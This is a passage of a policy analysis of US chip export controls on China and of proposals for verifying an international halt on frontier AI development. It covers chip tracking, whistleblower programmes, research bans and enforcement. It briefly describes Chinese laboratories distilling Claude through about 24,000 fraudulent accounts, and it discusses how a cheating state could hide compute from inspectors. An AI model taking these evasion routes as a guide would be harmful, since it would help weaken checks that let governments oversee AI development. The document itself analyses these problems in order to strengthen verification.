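Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. Product plans can slip, and the comparison leaves out other Chinese and American chip companies. Huawei's output could also grow even as this percentage falls. If Nvidia's output tripled from 2026 to 2027, for example, Huawei's would grow by half.

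The highest ratio, 400 to 1, comes from multiplying two estimates in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee by Anthropic's head of national security. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many. But one of the officials he cites, Jeffrey Kessler, had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. A hundred times that would be 20 million, probably several times what Nvidia sold that year, so 400 to 1 looks much too high.

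China's installed compute also differs from its chip output because its data centres contain many American-designed chips. If Huawei makes only a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia but China has a fifth as much as the United States, most of China's compute probably came from chips bought before the controls, chips the rules allowed at the time, or smuggled chips.

Smuggling is the hardest of these to measure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. CNAS based this on press reports of individual cases, so it had to guess how many went unreported. Court records give firmer but partial numbers. As Anthropic notes, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5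 billion of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $350,000, this one alleged scheme involved about 57,000 chips.

Even CNAS's middle estimate of smuggled chips is about as large as Huawei's production, though it covers a different year. But it is less than a sixth of the chips that Washington approved for sale in six months. If Beijing had let those chips in, they would have added more to China's compute than a typical year of smuggling.

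### Why the models are closer than the compute

Chinese models trail American ones by perhaps six months, while the gap in compute equals more than a year of growth. The lag in models is shorter partly because the export controls came late and left loopholes. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough of early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary before the United States tightened the checks on chip factories. Such stockpiles lose value every year as newer chips outperform them.

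Chinese companies also train models abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. They could do this because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and that some of this training may have happened outside China. A count of machines in China misses this compute, so the real gap was probably smaller than the Federal Reserve's figure implies. The November rule should widen the gap if the government can enforce it.

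Chinese companies have also become good at saving compute. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta reported 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of roughly similar ability released five months earlier. Neither figure includes failed experiments, and Meta's model was not the most efficient American model. Anthropic argues that efficiency can't replace compute, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and those with more chips can run more of them. Both points can be true, but a follower that can see what worked for the leader can skip experiments it knows will fail.

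Distillation is the most disputed explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that is 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. This is too little to replace the main part of training, but it might help a lot in the last stage, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools.

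Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet the strongest Chinese models of 2026 have come from Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek rather than MiniMax. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation determines which laboratories get near the frontier, although the figures cover only the accounts that Anthropic caught and exclude distillation from other companies' models.

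Anthropic also mentions that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. If so, they benefit from the leader in two ways, and cutting off access to the models would affect both. But the follower would keep its stockpiles, rented chips and efficiency if the leader stopped. In Gan's catch-up model, these count towards the follower's own research, so they shorten the catch-up time.

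### What would have happened without controls

Chhabra told the senators that the important question was where the United States would be without the controls. That is very hard to answer. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rules, so almost the whole race between American and Chinese chatbots has taken place under controls, and there is no earlier period to compare it with. There is also no similar field that was not subject to the controls, as RNA interference was not subject to the American limits on stem cell research.

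Chinese AI laboratories were also held back because they had less money than American ones and had to satisfy censors. Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before October 2022, so one can't attribute all of the industry's progress since then to Washington.

The best evidence that the controls mattered comes from Chinese companies. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said that a shortage of compute is holding them back and have blamed export controls for it. This is embarrassing to admit to investors, which is a reason to believe them. Licence applications also suggest a shortage. Companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips, 17 times as many as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. Customers with enough Chinese chips would not need millions of American ones, although some exporters may have asked to ship more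 than they expected to sell.

Evidence of a shortage doesn't show how much the shortage widened the gap between models. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so if the controls halved China's compute, they slowed its own research by 29%. With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the catch-up formula gives the leader about two more months from that slowdown. Controls would also tend to widen the gap before any pause began, which this calculation leaves out.

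### Whether controls preserved the lead or spurred a rival

Anthropic argues that without controls China would have everything it needs to build AI as good as America's. Chhabra supports this in his testimony, noting that China added more than 400 gigawatts of electricity generation in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, and trains far more scientists and engineers. He concludes that compute is the only important thing China lacks. He also points out that Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China had to "face up to the gap" in key technologies.

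Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes much of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He has warned that controls could speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead to supply chains that later controls can't reach. How much this matters depends on how soon AI transforms the balance of power. If that happens by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 would come too late to help China. If it takes a decade or more, which Ding thinks is closer to how electricity and other general technologies spread, the United States would be giving up its leverage over China before the most important part of the competition.

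*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, cites DeepSeek's success and Huawei's efforts to rebuild the chip supply chain as signs that the controls are failing. It predicts that the chip shortage will ease as Chinese production grows. It puts the cost of disruption to Nvidia, ASML and other suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't show how that figure was calculated. The essay argues that treating AI as a race for a decisive advantage could tempt the United States or China to attack the other's data centres, or China to act against Taiwan.

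On substitution, Anthropic argues that Beijing started its big chip programmes years before the controls and still can't make enough advanced chips. Controls on equipment are the main reason to expect this shortage to continue. China has never been able to buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories make their best chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Chhabra considers equipment a longer-lasting source of leverage than chips, because finished chips are easier to stockpile or smuggle than a full set of machines. He concedes that allies acted too slowly to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling equipment, the same problem CoCom had with its members. Tang reports that bills in the US Senate would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

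Beijing refused the H200 and protected its chipmakers instead, which suggests that a lack of American chips was not the only thing driving China to make its own. Renewed sales would therefore do little to stop substitution now, though the controls may still have helped start it. A government whose supply has been cut off once has good reason not to depend on it again, and Washington's two reversals on the H20 within a few months can only have strengthened that reason.

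Current evidence suggests the controls probably kept China's compute well below what its companies wanted, and Chinese chipmakers are still far from making up the shortfall. The claim that the controls preserved America's lead in models is weaker, because nobody has separated their effect from those of money, talent and copying. The critics' strongest claims are about the 2030s and can't be tested yet. The essay supports its argument by describing China's leading AI companies as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That description already looks doubtful, because the four buyers that the House committee singled out are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

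Most of the companies in this dispute stand to gain from the policy they recommend. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and with everyone for chips, so it benefits if fewer chips go to China, although it gave up customers when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Technopolis News reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecasts the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. American controls protect Huawei's home market, whatever Chinese officials say about them. Ding does not sell chips, but he has written a book arguing that technologies spread slowly. He points out that several former Biden officials who shaped AI policy now work for Anthropic.

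### Controls as a bargaining chip

Supporters often say that controls make an agreement more likely. They argue that a follower has more reason to accept a limit if it expects to lose the race, so the leader should keep its advantage until there is a treaty and give it up as part of the deal. Anthropic similarly thinks talks on AI safety will go best while America has a large lead.

Whether this works depends on what the leader offers. In a calculation based on Gan's agreement game, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout when control is split equally. If chip controls would leave China with only 40% of control after a race, the value of racing falls from 1.0 to 0.76.

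| What the agreement gives China | Value of complying | Chance of detection needed to deter China |
|---|---|---|
| Half of control | 2.5 | 29% |
| 40% of control | 2.14 | 43% |

If the agreement treats the two countries as equals, the controls make China a little easier to deter. If it locks in the advantage the controls created, they make China harder to deter. Amodei's plan is closer to the second case because it would protect the American lead.

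The leader could compensate the follower for unequal terms by relaxing its controls. China is already turning down the H200, however, so offering it would be of little use. China would presumably value the best chips or chipmaking machines more, but the leader couldn't take those back if China later broke the agreement. Rented compute would be a better concession because the leader can cut it off at any time, as it can with the shared discoveries in Stafford and Trager's model. For the same reason, a follower might not accept rented compute as compensation for a lasting limit.

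Ding and the Cairo Review essay argue that controls make an agreement less likely by destroying trust. The essay blames American policy for blocking progress on international safety rules, and notes that China retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals. One reply is that the diplomatic damage is already done, so lifting the controls now would give up leverage without regaining much trust. But governments do respond when a rival withdraws a hostile measure, even if they don't forget it.

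The past few months don't fit either view neatly. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on data centres took effect, and according to Bessent, they agreed there that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Controls evidently don't rule out all cooperation. But neither agreement requires either country to give up any AI capability, and the dispute over chips is still unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

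The need to maintain good relations with Beijing has also weakened the controls. Tang reports that Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations. The Commerce Department's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. If Washington holds back enforcement to protect a trade truce, Beijing also has leverage over the controls.

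Ding raises another problem for anyone who hopes to follow denial with a mutual limit. Some proposals for verifying compliance rely on features built into chips. American companies could add these features to the chips they sell to China, but the more China relies on its own chips, the more verification would depend on Chinese chipmakers agreeing to add them too.

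## Technical studies of verification and enforcement

Inspectors could start counting AI chips as soon as two governments gave them access, but nobody yet has a reliable way to show a distrustful rival what those chips are computing. Most research on verification aims to solve this problem. Much of it comes from MIRI, which wants AI development to stop and so has a motive to find that governments could enforce a halt. Its researchers nevertheless report that most of the verification tools aren't ready.

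### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would govern it through an Executive Council, initially as its only members, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The halt in development would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

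The draft limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer shows inspectors its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ceiling is a third of the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek's V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it, and their owners could keep running them.

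Scher and his co-authors list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. That seems overstated for the models themselves, because American companies would keep their best finished models and Chinese companies probably couldn't train anything as good under the ceiling. But the United States could no longer use its extra compute to get further ahead, and China could still narrow the gap a little through distillation. Training V3 further on all the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic traced to Chinese laboratories would take fewer than 10²² operations, so the training limits would not require anyone to report it.

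The draft also restricts chips, research and, less directly, the use of AI in research. These limits differ in how easily a rival can check them and in what each side has to reveal. The table's last column is an inference from what each side has to hide.

| Limit on | Tools that exist | Tools that need development | Who probably gives up more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Declarations, sales records, inspections, cameras | Chips that securely report their own location | The follower, if it relies on secrecy about its data centres |
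| Large training runs | Inspectors on site | Devices that record or confirm what chips compute | The leader, whose code and models are worth more to a rival |
| Research methods | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, resident auditors | Automated code review that both sides trust | The leader, which has more unpublished methods |
| Internal use of AI | Filters that companies run on their own models | Proof that the filters cover every relevant chip | The leader, which can run more AI researchers |

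### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reviewed earlier research and talked to experts about how one state could check another's compliance with such an agreement. They assumed that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars. Checks are unlikely to make cheating impossible for such a government, so Scher and Thiergart aimed to make it far harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, which would stretch a three-month run to more than 25 years.

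The simplest check needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI chips, and inspectors visit the data centres, count a random sample and leave cameras to confirm that the chips aren't moved. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which hold few or no AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Chips already in use are harder to account for, because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central register.

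The draft agreement would give countries 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and put it in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s from their size and electricity use. They are unsure whether agencies can find those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Enforcing a limit of 16 would therefore depend on each government searching honestly within its own borders.

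Chips that inspectors miss would matter more to the lagging country. If the United States has nine times China's compute and inspectors overlook 5% of the chips in each country, the overlooked American chips equal 45% of China's total, while the overlooked Chinese chips equal about half a per cent of the American total. China therefore has a strong reason to want accurate counts, even though it would also have to reveal more that is now secret, including smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues put the smuggled chips at between 100,000 and a million H100s.

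Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would respond to coded signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each response would show roughly how far the chip was from the server. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to make another device respond in the chip's place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected secure versions to take at least two years. They thought an add-on device for existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. A year later Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such security features and still expected them to take two to five years. New chips would also have to replace old ones, and in China the new chips would increasingly have to come from Chinese manufacturers, the difficulty Ding raised.

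### Checking what the chips are doing

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check how a country is using its AI chips. They reviewed the literature and asked 18 experts, in fields from computer security to international relations, to point out errors and gaps in their findings or answer narrower technical questions.

One method breaks verification into four questions: whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether it accounts for all use of the known data centres, and whether there are hidden data centres. A careful violator will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations on three of the questions and 20% on the fourth, their chance of catching a careful violator is about 20%.

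Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself.

| Layer | How it works | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a record of its work that its owner can't secretly alter | Early versions exist but are probably open to hacking |
| Network taps | Devices on the connections between chips compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
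| Sensors | Meters estimate the total work done, and inspectors repeat samples of the declared work | Several technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely, perhaps for a reward | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Already in use |

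They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, including various ways to cheat. That is encouraging, but an outline of a defence is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived an attack by a capable intelligence agency. The work also had little funding. Baker and colleagues mention grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of add-on devices, about the price of 130 H100s, and expected a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware tools.

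With the sensor layer, a low ceiling is harder to check than a high one. A data centre logs what its chips do, and inspectors confirm that the logged work is real and fills nearly all the available hours. At the chip speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s would reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. That is about 0.13% of their capacity over three months, too little for inspectors to notice if their estimates are off by even 1%. Baker and colleagues were considering much larger violations, in which thousands of chips run for months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 40 times as many operations as the ceiling allows.

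Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder check that could help. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between small groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers, but training across groups would be inefficient. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. A lower ceiling would require smaller groups.

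Most other checks on training expose valuable secrets, and the leader has more of them to lose. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in older arms control. A feature called Confidential Computing might reduce the exposure by running an agreed test on encrypted information and releasing only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Another option is a small computing centre guarded by both countries, so that each can verify that little more than a "pass" or "fail" leaves the building. The leader would gain most from either method if it works against a determined state.

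### Relying on people

Until the technical layers are ready, verifying an agreement would depend heavily on information from people involved in AI projects. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of them might disclose a violation, as might the builders and technicians not listed. But a government that planned to cheat could use a smaller group and watch it closely, so Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of all three personnel layers unclear.

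Money and protection could encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would cancel secrecy contracts that stop people from reporting violations and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

These methods would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. American AI employees change jobs often, talk to journalists and sign open letters, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would take a much greater risk. In the first years of an agreement, when verification would rely mostly on the personnel layers, the leader might therefore be easier to monitor than the laggard. Washington would need its intelligence agencies to collect the information about China that these methods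 missed.

### Why methods are harder to ban than hardware

A cap on training compute weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a hundredfold obstacle to cheating would disappear in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the draft's ceiling today, but after five years of such progress they could train an equally capable model in three days. Progress can also jump, as it did when the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave a sevenfold gain by itself.

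The draft therefore also restricts research into how to train general-purpose AI better, spread training across many places, and improve the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Inspectors can count, move, switch off or destroy chips, so limits on hardware can reverse past growth in compute. Limits on research can at best prevent further discoveries, because people who already know a better training method can still pass it on in conversation even if their notes are destroyed.

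A halt leaves each side with what it already knows, which at first favours the leader because it has more unpublished methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that these methods are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to keep secret. During a ten-year halt, some would probably leak to the follower, and the leader would have no new ones to replace them. The leader's advantage in chips would not pass to the follower in the same way.

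The draft could speed this up. It limits runs above 10²² operations to techniques on an approved list, and it bars the technical body from withholding information from Washington or Beijing. An American company with a secret method would have to reveal it or stop using it in those runs.

Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at known AI organisations and five at the use of declared chips, while three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. The ranking within each group is informal and based on judgement, since nobody has tried most of these measures on AI research. Some have precedents in other fields. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way.

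Peter Barnett, whose research Scher cites, found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to learn which are worth using. Inspectors could also review the code for every large declared run for undisclosed methods. A secret research group might still make discoveries, but it could not use them on the biggest, monitored clusters without a high risk of exposure.

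A ban would also deter research, because few companies would fund illegal work and most researchers want a lawful job. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10% efficiency would improve by about 12% a year instead of tripling, and the hundredfold obstacle would last for about 40 years. That result depends on human researchers still being scarce.

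### When AI does the research

When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, it wasn't obvious to them that existing AI systems could speed up AI research much. They could therefore focus on training and let finished models run fairly freely. AI now does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, so an agreement signed today would have to control what companies do with models they already have.

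Companies already filter users' requests for help with biological weapons and other forbidden subjects. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but it would be hard to prove to a foreign inspector that the filter covered all the relevant chips. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a small undeclared data centre could do a lot of research. Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only models from an approved list, but that would need chips that can prove which model they are running, and reliable tests of what a model can do.

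Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for a research ban, and that automation makes it worse. A secret project now needs both chips and experts. If AI can do the experts' work, the project needs little besides chips, and there are fewer people who could be interviewed or blow the whistle. The personnel layers of verification, which are the most ready, would then weaken while the technical layers were still being developed. One small advantage is that inspectors can monitor an AI system closely without invading anyone's privacy.

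The US government could enforce Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement on American companies by law and place evaluators inside them. It would have much more trouble showing the Chinese government that those companies were complying, or checking whether Chinese companies were. Such a limit would slow the leader more, but the follower would have to trust records it could barely check. Open-weight models add another difficulty because, like published methods, they can't be recalled after release.

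### Non-members and the sale of chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Under their draft agreement, members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stay out. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Members could keep, buy and make AI chips, which gives countries a reason to join.

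If China joined, much of present American policy towards it would be reversed. Members could normally sell chips to one another, so the draft would in effect end the export controls on Nvidia's best products, although China would have to put them in monitored data centres. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which gives the United States a veto, because a country could build up its factories and then leave. The ban on research into better chips would also tend to keep Chinese manufacturers behind TSMC. China could have the compute it wants for running existing models, but it would still depend on others for the best chips.

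### Enforcement

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request an inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved, and the others would agree not to retaliate.

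The council takes these decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself. The procedure could discipline a smaller country, but not either of the two that matter most. Between those two, the draft relies on each country's own intelligence and its willingness to act alone, which the draft permits. This resembles the threat of sabotage behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but with clearer rules about what would provoke an attack. Even an inspection right that no country can veto may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections that the other side may not refuse, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

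Evidence will often be ambiguous, and bombing a data centre over an unexplained power reading would be reckless. Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate as suspicion grows, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to closer inspection of one site, a temporary shutdown of some chips and partial penalties. Each step takes time, and the inspected country may need only a few months to gain an advantage. A leader with little time to respond would have to act on weaker evidence than one with more time.

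### Leaving or ending an agreement

Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The leader would lose more under this rule because it has more chips, but neither the United States nor China is likely to surrender its data centres to comply with a treaty it is leaving. The draft mentions stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or placing data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

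Finke assumes that no such switches exist and makes leaving much easier. A country could withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke has in mind a state outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips to rival the leaders and is starting to build a data centre for them. The notice period is no longer than the shortest time needed to build one, so members could resume work before the outsider was ready. If no outsider could plausibly do this, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

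The notice period also protects members from one another. In Gan's main example, a follower that resumes work after a two-year pause catches up in 5.7 months. Four months' notice would give the leader nearly ten months' warning before the follower caught up, if the follower kept to the limit until its notice ran out. Under Finke's terms, a departing country keeps its chips, so the side with more compute can still race harder after the agreement ends.

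Finke's agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not accept the conditions, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

The best conditions for ending the restrictions would measure whether AI had become safe enough, but such conditions are hard to verify. Finke, who assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, argues that if the leader's main concern is safety, a larger lead lets the signatories put more weight on measuring the danger accurately and less on having a clear test. A leader with a narrow lead would presumably worry more about a long dispute over whether the conditions had been met, and might prefer a fixed date.

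It is easy to check whether a set date has passed, but developers can prepare for that date by stockpiling chips. A follower that feared the leader's compute overhang would have reason to insist on limiting chip stocks as well as training.

The two designs also differ in what happens when members disagree. Finke's agreement ends unless they agree to extend it, so a country that expects to win a renewed race can end it by refusing. Scher and colleagues' agreement continues unless the council agrees to change it, so a country that benefits from the freeze can block any relaxation of the limits, and its rival can escape them only by withdrawing.
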